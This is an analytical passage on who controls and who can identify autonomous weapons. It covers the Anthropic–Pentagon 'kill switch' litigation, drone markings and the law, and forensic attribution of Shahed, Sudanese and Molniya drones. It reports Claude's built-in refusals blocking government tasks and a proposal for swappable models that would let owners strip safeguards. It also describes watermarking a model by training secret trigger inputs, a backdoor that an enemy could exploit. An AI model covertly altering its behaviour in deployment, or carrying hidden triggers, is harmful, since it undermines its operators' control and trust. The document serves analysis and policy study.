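The buyers still depend on the United States for spare parts, software updates and much of the data that helps the aircraft recognise threats. Washington could therefore make a foreign fleet less capable over weeks or months without a kill switch. That gives a supplier political leverage, but it wouldn't stop an aircraft already on its way to a target.

In 2026 a dispute over AI software brought the question of who holds the switch into court. Anthropic, developer of the Claude AI models, had supplied the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department asked in autumn 2025 for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on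 lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

In a memorandum giving the department's reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable its technology or alter the model's behaviour during military operations if it felt that someone had crossed its "redlines". If that were true, a private company would have held a kill switch over software the military was using.

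The court record does not support the claim. Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April that it could not see into the deployed models and had no "kill switch" for them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In the California case, it submitted sworn statements that a deployed model does not change, that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down, and that it cannot see what military users ask it. Updating a model requires training a new one, which the department tests before deciding whether to use it.

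Those statements came from Anthropic executives, who had an obvious interest in the outcome. But the department offered no evidence against them, even though it controlled the systems and had begun an audit for malicious changes. Michael repeated the shut-off claim in a declaration of 17 March and left it out of another a week later. The department then told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the government had conceded the point, and found the designation unlawful.

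The restriction on autonomous warfare was a contract term, not a kill switch. The court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used the model. If the department had broken the term, the company might never have found out.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion of Claude under a different statute in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Two of the three judges held that the department had ample support for seeing a security risk. They noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users, and that a dispute had arisen over its use in an overseas military operation. The California court had examined one such refusal, involving a health agency's use of the ordinary commercial model, and found that Anthropic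 had worked promptly to fix it.

The two rulings are compatible on whether a kill switch exists. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after deployment, and the appeals court relied instead on the company's control over training and possible updates. The statute in the California case also concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

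Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

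The dispute shows how a military is likely to react to a switch that somebody else holds. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can create an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. This is a strong argument against a supplier-held kill switch on a weapon, because a commander whose air defences stop working during an attack is in danger whatever the supplier intended.

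Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats Anthropic's restrictions as a safeguard, and the department's rejection of them as a sign that it is unlikely to uphold meaningful limits on its own weapons. That worry is reasonable, but suppliers are a weak check. The article also reports that the department quickly signed an agreement with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI that allowed any lawful use. A supplier can refuse to let its own product be used in autonomous weapons, but it cannot stop a government from building them if another capable supplier agrees.

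States that do not want suppliers to hold the switch can try to build systems that keep suppliers from influencing the decision. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes several ways a vendor can shape military action without any formal authority, including built-in refusals, updates that change a model's behaviour, and the threat of withdrawing the service. It proposes treating commercial models as replaceable parts of a system that the state controls, with its own rules, logs and fallback options. The state could then freeze a version, go back to an older one, or switch to another supplier.

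The proposal is conceptual, and Wei and Shu report no trial of it. It would deal with a supplier's leverage fairly well, but would require building and testing at least two models for every important task. It would also let a state replace a model whose built-in refusals it disliked, so a determined owner could remove any safeguard that exists only in the supplier's model. Wei and Shu do say that a model's output must never directly trigger an attack, a rule that autonomous weapons break by definition.

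## The kinds of identifying mark

An identifying mark is useful only if somebody can read it and draw a sound conclusion from it, usually about who carried out an attack. Most marks are added at the factory, so by themselves they identify only the maker. After leaving the factory, a drone may pass through an exporter, a buying government and a depot before a front-line unit launches it, or an enemy may capture and launch it. To trace a weapon from its maker to its user, investigators need records of each transfer or a mark that the user added.

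Autonomous weapons make it harder to identify who used them. The engineering association IEEE warned in its *Ethically Aligned Design* guidelines that such weapons are well suited to covert use that nobody can attribute.

### Marks and traces

A mark, in the strict sense, is something someone puts on a weapon so that others can identify it. A trace is any other feature that reveals the weapon's origin, such as the brand of a motor, the way a worker soldered a circuit board, or a fragment of reused code. The same feature can be both. A chip maker prints a batch code to track faulty chips, but for someone investigating a drone strike, the code is an accidental trace.

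A trace such as a chip can be weak evidence of who launched a weapon. Ukrainian investigators have found many American-made chips in the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia launches, but this doesn't show that the United States launched them. The trail from a chip often ends with a distributor who sold thousands of them to buyers it knew little about. Many traces together can be strong evidence. If 50 wrecks share a design, a set of parts and the same soldering habits, they probably came from one factory, and all of that is much harder to fake than a painted flag.

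### Six kinds of mark

| Mark | Who can read it | From how far | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| National insignia | Anyone who knows the symbol | Tens of metres on a small drone, much further on a large one | The state whose symbol the weapon carries |
| Serial number | Anyone holding the weapon, though only the record-keeper knows what the number refers to | Arm's length | The maker, and the buyer if the records are complete |
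| Broadcast radio identification | Anyone with a suitable receiver | Hundreds of metres, or kilometres with a good antenna | The identity that somebody set the transmitter to send |
| Signature on a command | Someone with the stored command and the key that checks it | Only from recovered memory or an intercepted message | That somebody with the signing key issued the command |
| Digital watermark | Someone who knows the secret test and can run the software | Only from readable memory | Whose software or AI model the weapon used |
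| Log | Whoever has the memory and any key that unlocks it | Only from readable memory | What the weapon recorded about its mission |

The size of a painted mark limits the distance from which people can read it. A person with normal eyesight can read a letter whose height is about 1/700 of the viewing distance, so letters 10 centimetres tall on the side of a quadcopter are legible from about 70 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers that distance in three and a half seconds. A serial number in 3-millimetre characters is legible from about 2 metres. On small weapons, both marks are therefore mostly useful to people examining a wreck.

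Only some forms of command authentication leave usable evidence. If the weapon and the command post share one secret key, the weapon can reject an outsider's orders. But whoever recovers the weapon may also recover the key and could use it to forge an order afterwards, so a stored order proves little to a court. Digital signatures, which Zittrain suggested for renewal codes, avoid this problem because the weapon never holds the signing key. An order with a valid signature in a wrecked drone's memory is good evidence that somebody with the signing key gave it, though investigators would still have to connect that key to a particular unit. Some autonomous weapons receive no orders in flight, so the army would have to sign the mission file that it loads before launch.

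A developer can watermark an AI model by training it to give odd answers to a few secret inputs. Suppose a developer trains a model that sorts images into ten classes to give a particular wrong label to each of 12 secret images. A model that chose labels at random would match all 12 about once in a trillion attempts (0.1 to the power of 12). If the model in a drone matches all 12, that is strong evidence that it is the developer's model or a copy. The match does not identify the army that used the drone, because several armies may have copied the same model or started from one that anybody can download.

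This kind of watermark is also a deliberate flaw in the weapon. An enemy who learned the secret inputs might be able to use them to mislead the weapon, so the developer would have to choose inputs that could never appear on a battlefield.

A log is the least like a mark because it records events. It identifies the user only if it includes something tied to the user, such as a signed mission file or the launch position.

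### Remote ID for civilian drones

Civilian aviation already has a compulsory radio mark. In the United States, most drones that owners must register must also broadcast Remote ID, a short message sent about once a second. It contains an identification number, the drone's position, altitude and speed, and the position of its control station. Older drones with an add-on transmitter send the take-off point instead of the control station's position. The European Union has similar rules.

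Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive a drone's Remote ID message, but only the Federal Aviation Administration can match the number in it to a registered owner. The agency can share that information with police. This division is sensible because a neighbour can report a drone without learning who owns it. The rule also allows a drone to send a temporary code for each flight instead of its permanent serial number. Remote ID is close to the 2014 proposal to register a custodian for every autonomous robot.

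Remote ID would do much less for weapons. The transmitter sends whatever identity someone has given it, and the scheme works because most civilian owners have no reason to lie and face a penalty if they do. The manufacturing rules also exempt drones made for the US government. A state could require similar transmitters on its military drones in peacetime, particularly over its own territory, but a unit about to attack will not want to broadcast its position every second.

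### Marks that the law already requires

Three existing sets of rules require marks on weapons, and a one-way attack drone can fall outside all of them.

The clearest wording is in the CCW's mines protocol, the United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996), which prohibits the use of mines produced after it took effect unless they carry the country of origin, the month and year of production, and a serial or lot number. The mark should be visible, legible, durable and resistant to the environment "as far as possible". The protocol's entry in the UN treaty collection, *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), lists 106 parties and shows that it has been in force since December 1998.

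These marks help a deminer identify a mine, but not the army that laid it. The country of origin is where the factory is, and a lot number may cover thousands of mines sold to several buyers. The protocol separately requires armies to record the mines they lay. For mines scattered from a distance, the record must include the estimated area, the number and types of mine, the date and time, and the self-destruct period. Armies must retain these records, which makes them a fairly close precedent for logs. The records are useful only if people fill them in properly, which did not happen for the unrecorded Gator missions of 1991.

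The protocol covers munitions "placed under, on or near the ground" that a person or vehicle sets off by coming close. A drone that flies around looking for a target falls outside that definition. The ICRC's *Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes a drone that delivers a mine, where the mine rules apply, from a one-way drone that is itself the munition. So a drone that needs no marks itself may still have to drop marked mines. A drone designed to land beside a road and explode when a vehicle passes is a harder case, but there is a good argument that it becomes a mine on landing and therefore needs the marks from the start.

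Air-warfare law uses a different kind of mark. The Commission of Jurists' *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923), which also cover air warfare, require every military aircraft to carry an exterior mark of its nationality and military character. The mark must be as large as possible, visible from above, below and both sides, and impossible to alter in flight. The rules forbid false marks and allow only military aircraft to take part in hostilities.

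No state ratified those rules, but Mateusz Piątkowski, a Polish law professor, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Military Markings and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2022) that the duty to mark became customary law, which binds states without a treaty. States have since applied it less strictly. Many air forces now paint small grey insignia that are hard to see, and no state has protested.

Whether this duty applies to a one-way drone depends on whether it is an aircraft. HPCR's *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* (2009), a restatement of the law by a group of experts convened at Harvard, defines an aircraft as any vehicle, manned or unmanned, that the air can support, including vehicles with rotary wings. It defines a missile as a self-propelled unmanned weapon, guided or ballistic, launched from an aircraft, a warship or a land-based launcher.

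A winged attack drone fired from a rail on a truck meets the manual's definitions of both an aircraft and a missile. As an aircraft it would need national markings, because among aircraft the manual allows only military ones to attack, and a military aircraft must bear its state's marks. The definition of a missile doesn't require markings. A quadcopter fits that definition less well, since it takes off without a launcher. Autonomy doesn't prevent a drone from counting as a military aircraft, because the manual accepts one that its crew has only "preprogrammed".

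Opinion leans towards treating one-way drones as munitions. Watkin (2025), in *Drone Warfare*, compares them to cruise missiles and loitering munitions, and the ICRC's position leans the same way. Piątkowski leaves the question open but insists that any drone that counts as an aircraft must meet every requirement for a military aircraft. Military practice is mixed. Ukraine marks its large, reusable Bayraktar TB2 drones and Russia marks its Orions, which are also large and reusable, but Russia's smaller Orlan and the commercial quadcopters on both sides have flown without marks.

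The most workable dividing line is whether the army expects the drone to come back. A quadcopter that drops grenades and returns would need a mark, and one that dives into a trench would not. This has odd results, because soldiers can use the same quadcopter either way, and strapping a warhead to it would change its legal status. Some weapons also fit both categories. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) gives the example of the Israeli Rotem, a loitering munition that can return if it finds nothing to attack.

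States also have less reason to mark a drone than a fighter jet. Piątkowski describes markings as a "protective umbrella" for the crew, because they help to show that its members are lawful combatants. A drone has nobody aboard, and the unit that launches an autonomous one may be hard to link to it anyway. This marking duty also would not apply to a civil war like the one in Sudan, because the status of military aircraft does not exist in such wars.

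The rules on small arms come closest to what an investigator needs. Under the United Nations' *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace* (2005), a political commitment, not a treaty, states should ensure that each weapon carries a unique mark. The mark normally gives the manufacturer, the country and a serial number, and it should be on a part whose loss would permanently disable the weapon. States should keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and other records, including import and export records, for at least 20. They should also answer each other's tracing requests.

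The instrument does not cover attack drones, because it applies only to weapons a person can carry that launch a projectile "by the action of an explosive". It would require marks on a rifle mounted on a drone, but not on a drone with a warhead. The instrument also excludes ammunition, which would leave out one-way drones if they count as munitions. Germany argued strongly for including ammunition, according to BICC, a German research institute.

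Even if states extended the instrument to drones, a trace would often not reach the attacker. A trace follows a weapon from its factory, or from the point of import, to the point where it became illicit, for example when somebody sold it without a licence. If an army buys drones legally and then kills civilians with them, the drones are not illicit unless the law of the country where they fell makes them so. The instrument requires marks on imported weapons only "to the extent possible", which the Small Arms Survey (2006) called a crucial weakness because many traces begin at import. A state can also refuse a trace request on national security grounds if it gives its reasons.

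The rule about marking an essential part would need rewriting for drones. A rifle has a frame or receiver that is hard to replace, but soldiers in a workshop can swap a drone's motors, circuit boards and airframe in minutes. It would be better to mark several parts with the same number, including those most likely to survive the explosion. Investigators could then tell when a wreck contains parts from different drones.

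### The Red Cross's digital emblem

The Red Cross is developing a computer-readable mark meant to protect whatever carries it, as a red cross painted on a hospital roof does. By the 1970s the ICRC had already concluded that a purely visual sign was no longer enough, and the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions added light and radio signals. One is a flashing blue light that identifies medical aircraft at night, as Swissinfo explains.

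The digital emblem would show an attacker who has reached a hospital's computer network that the law protects it. The ICRC began studying the idea in 2020 and later published a report concluding that the benefits outweigh the risks. The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* lists a consensus resolution of the 34th International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent that encourages further work. The ICRC launched the project's second phase in Geneva on 9 July 2026 with partners including Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and Microsoft, according to the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026).

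The technical standard was still a draft that month. Members of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's common protocols, were still listing what a system would have to do in *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026). A separate draft, *ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026), sets out a format for the emblem and a way to check who vouches for it. States would also have to define the emblem in humanitarian law, as they did for the painted ones.

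Linker's design is the best current model for a mark that a machine can both read and check. An autonomous weapon will need such marks to recognise a hospital by more than its appearance. But the design covers equipment connected to a network, so it would not stop a drone that views an ambulance through a camera unless designers added a signal the drone could receive.

SecurityWeek reports two objections to the emblem. It could show malicious hackers where soft targets are, and attackers could use it to pass off their own operations as protected. Exposure is a smaller problem for a hospital than for a drone unit, since an enemy usually already knows where the hospital is.

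### Marking a weapon's degree of autonomy

Other proposals would mark what a weapon can do by itself. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two specialists in military technology, discuss such marks in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They want to prevent accidental war. A warship's captain who meets an uncrewed boat in disputed waters may want to know whether a person is deciding how the boat reacts. The boat could show this with paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast.

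Horowitz and Scharre compare marking a weapon as autonomous to a fighter pilot tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath. The pilot's gesture is convincing because the missiles are really there. Autonomy is in the software, so a light that signals it doesn't prove that the weapon is autonomous. They conclude that such marks would work only if states had strong reasons to be truthful and little to gain from deception. A state might, for example, want others to think a piloted boat was autonomous, because people may be more reluctant to provoke a machine that they expect to fire back.

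The later CNAS study, on encounters between US and Chinese forces, makes the same problem more concrete. According to the study, another state can verify a system's lights, markings and broadcasts, but cannot readily verify whether the system is under remote control or which state owns or controls it. An observer can therefore check that a mark is there but not that it is true. The study also recommends a way for an uncrewed system to signal that its operator has lost control of it. This seems more promising, since the owner usually wants others to know that the behaviour is unintended.

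States would also have to agree on what the marks mean. Many weapons switch between modes, and the GGE's test applies regardless of which one is in use. A light could show the current mode or the most autonomous mode available, and a captain who mistook one for the other might react wrongly. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand can be as dangerous as no signal. Patriot crews misunderstood their own system's modes, and a foreign observer would know much less. Brazil has suggested a kind of shared vocabulary. Its 2025 paper, listed by Reaching Critical Will, proposes an IEEE robotics standard as a building block for confidence-building measures.

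All of this applies to peacetime and crises. In a war, an attacker who marked a drone as autonomous would mostly help the enemy choose a defence. One humanitarian argument for marking it anyway is that a soldier trying to surrender would know that no person was watching.

### When a mark exposes the operator

A mark that helps an investigator trace a drone may also help an enemy find the people who launched it. This happened in Ukraine with quadcopters made by the Chinese company DJI, which both armies have flown in large numbers. For airport safety, the drones broadcast an identification signal that included the pilot's position, and DJI sold police and airports a receiver for it called AeroScope. In March 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, complained publicly that Russian forces were using AeroScope, a serious danger to any pilot within artillery range.

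Investigators do not need most of what that signal contained. Police want a pilot's live position so that they can drive there and stop the flight, while investigators working months later want to know which army and unit were involved. A military mark can therefore identify the army and unit without giving the pilot's position.

Any broadcast still reveals the drone. A piloted drone is usually transmitting video already, so a short identity message adds little risk. An autonomous drone may fly without transmitting, as the quadcopters near Bakhmut reportedly did, and a compulsory broadcast would take away one of the main reasons for using it. Commanders would rightly object that this makes their weapons less effective, and it is hard to imagine an army complying during an attack.

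A serial number transmits nothing, but it can leak information too. In the Second World War, Allied economists estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. If numbering starts at 1 and has no gaps, a good estimate of the total is:

highest number found + (highest number found ÷ how many were found) − 1

If an enemy recovers 20 sequentially numbered drones and the highest number is 950, it can estimate that 950 + 950/20 − 1, or about 997, were built. A similar method estimated that Germany built 327 tanks in August 1942. German records found after the war showed 342, while conventional intelligence had estimated 1,550. A maker can easily prevent such estimates by giving each weapon a random number that means nothing without the maker's register.

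Logs are harder to make safe, because a log that shows what the weapon did will probably also show where it was launched. After a flight as short as the one near Bakhmut, an enemy who read the launch position from the wreck the same afternoon could direct artillery at the crew. Designers can have the weapon encrypt its log with a key that cannot decrypt it. The weapon's owner keeps the separate key needed for decryption, so a captor who takes the weapon apart cannot read the log.

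That protects the crew, but it also gives the owner a veto over the evidence. A state that suspects its own unit of a crime could decline to open the log, much as it can refuse a tracing request for a rifle. If a neutral body held part of the key, the state would still have a veto as long as opening the log required both parts. A body that could open logs alone would be an obvious target for spies.

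Delay is a better compromise, because revealing a launch position is dangerous for hours or days, while an inquiry can wait for months. The mines protocol already allows for delay. After active hostilities end, each side must hand over its records of mines in territory it no longer controls, but while either side still has forces in the other's territory, it may withhold them as far as its security requires. A similar rule for autonomous weapons could require every weapon to carry a plain national mark, a random serial number, and a locked log that the owner must open after a fixed period. The mark and serial number would endanger nobody. The length of the delay would matter a great deal to the families of the dead in a war that lasts for years.

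## Removed, forged and unreadable marks

A national mark and a serial number help an investigator only if they survive the explosion and somebody willing to read them finds the wreck. They also have to be hard to remove, or the attacker will take them off before launch, and hard to copy, or an enemy will put them on its own weapons. Wrecked drones from Ukraine, Sudan and the Gulf give a fair idea of how well marks meet each of these conditions.

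### What survives, and who reads it

A one-way drone destroys its own marks when it explodes, but some parts can survive. On the drones Russia launches at Ukraine, the engines and wingtip fins often do, presumably because the engine is solid metal and the fins are far from the warhead.

Drones that failed to explode provide better evidence. Some of the AI-guided drones that Russia sent to the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in 2026 came down largely intact, so reporters could photograph the computers inside them. A working self-destruct device would have destroyed this evidence. That is a good reason to prefer self-neutralization where it is safe enough, because it can disable a weapon and leave the serial number and memory intact. The GGE's "and/or" clause treats self-destruction and self-neutralization as interchangeable.

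Even a mark that rarely survives can identify a fleet. If one wreck in 20 has a legible number, investigators who examine 50 wrecks have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one number, which may be enough to identify the factory. But relatives asking about one particular attack have only a 5 percent chance that its wreck has a legible number.

The person reading a mark also has to be competent. Ball (2026), in *Emirati One-way Attack (OWA) Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAVs) in Iran & Sudan*, an analysis for the consultancy Armament Research Services, notes that an Iranian news agency presented a downed drone as Israeli when its parts match Emirati designs. In 2022 someone in Yemen filmed a related drone and mistook it for a Houthi one. Since most wrecks land on the victims' side of the front, the first people to examine them usually belong to one of the warring parties. If the attacker controls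 the ground, there may be no independent examination.

### How investigators traced the Shahed

On 13 September 2022 Ukraine published photographs of wreckage from a drone it said it had shot down near Kupiansk. The defence publisher Janes noted that its fin looked identical to those on drones that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had launched in an exercise the previous December. The Iranian drones had numbers between A401 and A522. The fin in Ukraine had the number M214 in what appeared to be the same font, with "Geran-2" added below in Cyrillic.

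Iran denied supplying the drones. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that "Russian equipment with Russian nomenclature is used", World of Aviation reported. The nomenclature was Russian, since the drones had a Russian name painted on the fin.

Because one country can copy another's design, investigators needed debris from a drone whose origin Iran did not dispute. They got it after 28 September 2022, when Iran attacked Kurdish groups in northern Iraq with missiles and drones and publicly claimed the attack. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Iranian UAVs in Ukraine* (2023) compares debris from that attack with debris that Ukraine recovered the same autumn. The engines are nearly identical, and the fins contain the same honeycomb-like material. The United States was arming Ukraine, but the agency published the photographs side by side so that others could check the match. Conflict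 Armament Research, which documents weapons in war zones, also concluded from its own examinations that the drones came from Iran.

It took longer to identify who made the engines. Evidence had been building against an Iranian firm called Mado since an attack on Saudi Arabia in 2019. But according to Conflict Armament Research's *New Evidence Confirms Identity of Iranian Drone Engine Maker*, the engines had no unique identifying marks, so even after years of comparing them nobody could be sure. In April 2023 the organisation announced that it had found the Mado brand name on engine parts, which settled the question (Stickings, 2023, *Iranian engine maker 'conclusively' linked to drones hitting Ukraine*).

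Dates on components can also rule out the excuse that a weapon came from old stock. Conflict Armament Research's *Ukraine* page describes a voltage converter that its investigators found in a Shahed in April 2023. Its markings showed that it was made between 9 and 15 January, so the part was installed and the drone shipped and launched within about three months. Such a date does little to identify who bought the part.

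Russia then began building the drones itself. In July 2023 the same investigators examined two wrecks that looked like Shaheds but contained electronic modules matching those in Russian surveillance drones, The Kyiv Independent reported. They concluded that Russia now had its own version. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Highlights of Institute Assessment of Alabuga Drone Documents* cautioned that Iran might instead have changed its design, or Russia might have repaired imported drones.

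Later evidence supports the investigators, though the objection was reasonable in 2023. *From Shahed to Geran*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes two Russian factories. The first drones from the Alabuga factory, assembled from Iranian parts, were almost identical to the imported ones except for the letter "Ы" on the wingtips. The Kupol factory in Izhevsk used the letter "К" and replaced the honeycomb lining with foam. The honeycomb had helped prove the Iranian link in 2022, but investigators could no longer expect to find it in every Geran.

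In early March 2026, a drone marked Geran-2 reportedly turned up near a port in Dubai after an Iranian attack. Kabachynskyi's *Iran Launches Russian Geran Drones*, published by a Ukrainian outlet, reports that the marks indicate the Kupol factory and that the serial number suggests production in about 2024. Kyiv Post could not verify the find, according to its article *Russian-Made Geran-2 Drone Reportedly Shot Down Over Dubai in Massive Iranian Strike*. If the reports are accurate, the mark was genuine and correctly identified a Russian factory, but anyone who inferred from it that Russia had launched the drone would probably have been wrong.

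A strike on a British air base the same month was also hard to attribute. On 1 March a Shahed-type drone hit a hangar at RAF Akrotiri in Cyprus, and many people assumed it had come from Iran. Middle East Eye's *UK says drone attack on Cyprus base was not launched from Iran* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence ruled this out from the drone's type and range, but could not at first establish where it had come from. Britain's most senior officer later said that an Iran-aligned group had launched it from Lebanon. Ivanyshyn's *Iranian drone that struck British air base contained Russian technology, Times reports* says that the wreck contained a Russian navigation system. Neither the Iranian design nor the Russian component would identify a group in Lebanon as the launcher.

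### Numbers scraped off in Sudan

Russia has little reason to hide its marks, since nobody doubts that it is bombing Ukraine. In Sudan, where the army is fighting a paramilitary called the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), foreign suppliers deny involvement and the marks disappear. A person who had inspected one of the RSF's attack drones told Human Rights Watch that it had no markings and that somebody had apparently scratched the serial numbers off its components. The Miami Herald's *Drones turn Sudan's 'forgotten' war into a relentless civilian killing field* describes the same thing in the remains of other drones, which a Los Angeles Times reporter examined near the city of Obeid in March 2026. Arms researchers who saw images of the remains said that dozens of Chinese companies sell copies of the fuselage, and that hobbyists use the engine in model aircraft.

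Even so, Ball has "moderate-to-high confidence" that the Emirati state-owned EDGE Group made the drones. The type that the reporter saw uses a warhead made by Halcon, part of EDGE. The United Arab Emirates displayed the same model at an exercise in February 2023, and satellite images show what look like three of them at an Emirati test site in 2021. Some of the warheads had the same Serbian fuze as bombs captured from the RSF in crates marked for delivery to the Emirati armed forces. The Emirates denies arming the RSF, but a UN mission reported in September 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that people and companies there had helped the RSF's operations.

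The warhead's design still identified its manufacturer, but scraping off the serial numbers made the investigation much slower and removed the most important detail, since the numbers could have identified the consignment and the buyer. The scraping is evidence that somebody expected a trace, though that could have been the supplier, a middleman or the RSF.

Ball's other conclusion, that the Emirates probably took part in attacks in Iran, is less secure, because the Sudanese case shows that Emirati drones end up in other hands. Ball bases it on a third model from the same family appearing in Iran in March 2026, on nobody having seen that model elsewhere, and on separate press reports of Emirati air strikes.

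Other marks in Sudan survive but do not identify the user. Human Rights Watch (2024) used lot numbers to date some ammunition to 2023, the year the war began, but one lot can go to many buyers. It also identified DJI drones that both sides appeared to be flying. A large military drone has far fewer possible users. Sudan Tribune (2026) reported that the UN mission found parts consistent with Turkey's Bayraktar Akinci in wreckage from strikes attributed to the army.

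A mark that a user adds can be more informative than the factory's. After three prison breaks by Islamic State in north-east Syria, Conflict Armament Research found the same distinctive added mark on many different kinds of weapon. It concluded that the weapons had once had a common custodian, probably the Syrian National Army, before Islamic State used them.

Police gun traces give a rough benchmark for how well serial numbers work in much easier conditions. The US firearms bureau (ATF) found a buyer for about three-quarters of the roughly 1.9 million guns that police asked it to trace between 2017 and 2021. Some traces failed because the number was defaced, others because the gun was old, records were missing or the request contained mistakes. Even a successful trace usually ends with the first retail buyer, who may not be the person who fired the gun. Traces of military drones would probably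 fail far more often, because no licensed dealer keeps sales records that foreign investigators can demand.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small Russian drone that looks like a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

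Seven weeks later, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reported that the drone had chosen its own final target. Kramer relied on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this and other strikes in the city. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The one that killed the three civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.

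Inside the drones, investigators found an unencrypted Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said they could therefore read the stored terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code listing the kinds of object it was trained to attack, such as propane tanks. They inferred that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and that once it was close it picked the exact target itself, most likely the propane tanks.

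These pieces of evidence are not equally strong. Without an antenna, nobody could have been steering the drone by radio, but older drones also fly to preset coordinates without a pilot. The computer could have been used only to compare the ground with the stored images. Only the code suggests that the drone selected a target, and the public has to rely on what Ukrainian officials say they read in it. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from reporters' photographs of two other drones. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

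The account is still credible, and much better documented than the one from Bakhmut. Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the strike. In April, CSIS researcher Bondar (2026) had described another Russian drone, the V2U, with the same combination of onboard computing and missing communication parts, and concluded that the V2U was probably fully autonomous.

Whether the Molniya was autonomous in the GGE's sense depends on whether its target was the petrol station or a propane tank there. If it was the station, people chose the target and the software only chose where to aim. If it was a tank, people supplied a category and the software decided which object belonged to it, which fits the GGE's wording. The second reading seems better, because the drone could have attacked any object at the station that its software took for a tank.

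Neither reading explains the deaths. The drone hit a wall on the way, so its software never chose the three people or the place where they died. A drone flying to preset coordinates might have hit the same wall, while a pilot watching video might have steered around it. Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone "outfitted with such a system". That careful wording is accurate, but the strike is better evidence of the danger of flying without a pilot than of choosing targets without one.

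The hardware did not lead to whoever gave the order. Nvidia says it does not sell the module in Russia, that resellers offer it widely, and that it cannot track products after sale. Ukrainian investigators have found the module in four families of Russian weapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The Insider reports that markings on one module from a cruise missile dated it to March 2025, well after the West restricted exports to Russia. The date helps officials enforce sanctions, but it does not identify the unit that launched the drone.

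The stored data suggests that the attack on the petrol station was deliberate, because somebody had loaded images of the route and trained the software to attack propane tanks. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been testing such drones on petrol stations and military recruitment centres. But the published account does not identify the programmer or the officer who approved the flight, or establish whether that officer knew that the drone might not clear the building. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths when the operators had selected "a target category, not a victim". That cannot be determined from the drone's parts, though a court could still ask why anybody had chosen a petrol station.

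Investigators learned this much only because the computer was readable. If Russia had encrypted it, they would have known only that the weapon had a camera, a commercial computer and no antenna. Russia now has a reason to encrypt these computers, since defenders can use the information too. In Zaporizhzhia, defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

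### Marks that owners disable

Soldiers had a much stronger reason to interfere with the mark broadcast by DJI drones, which revealed pilots' positions to anyone with the company's AeroScope receiver. DJI first maintained that the signal was encrypted, then admitted in April 2022 that it was not. In 2023 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and a partner institute decoded the pilot's position from it and found security flaws that would let an owner change a drone's serial number. Both armies began flying DJI drones with altered software that suppressed the broadcast.

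An enemy could therefore easily read the signal, and a determined owner could easily falsify it. A stronger technical lock might have delayed the changes, but pilots who expected artillery fire would have kept looking for a way around it. A required mark is much more likely to last if, like the factory letters on a Geran, it does not disadvantage its user.

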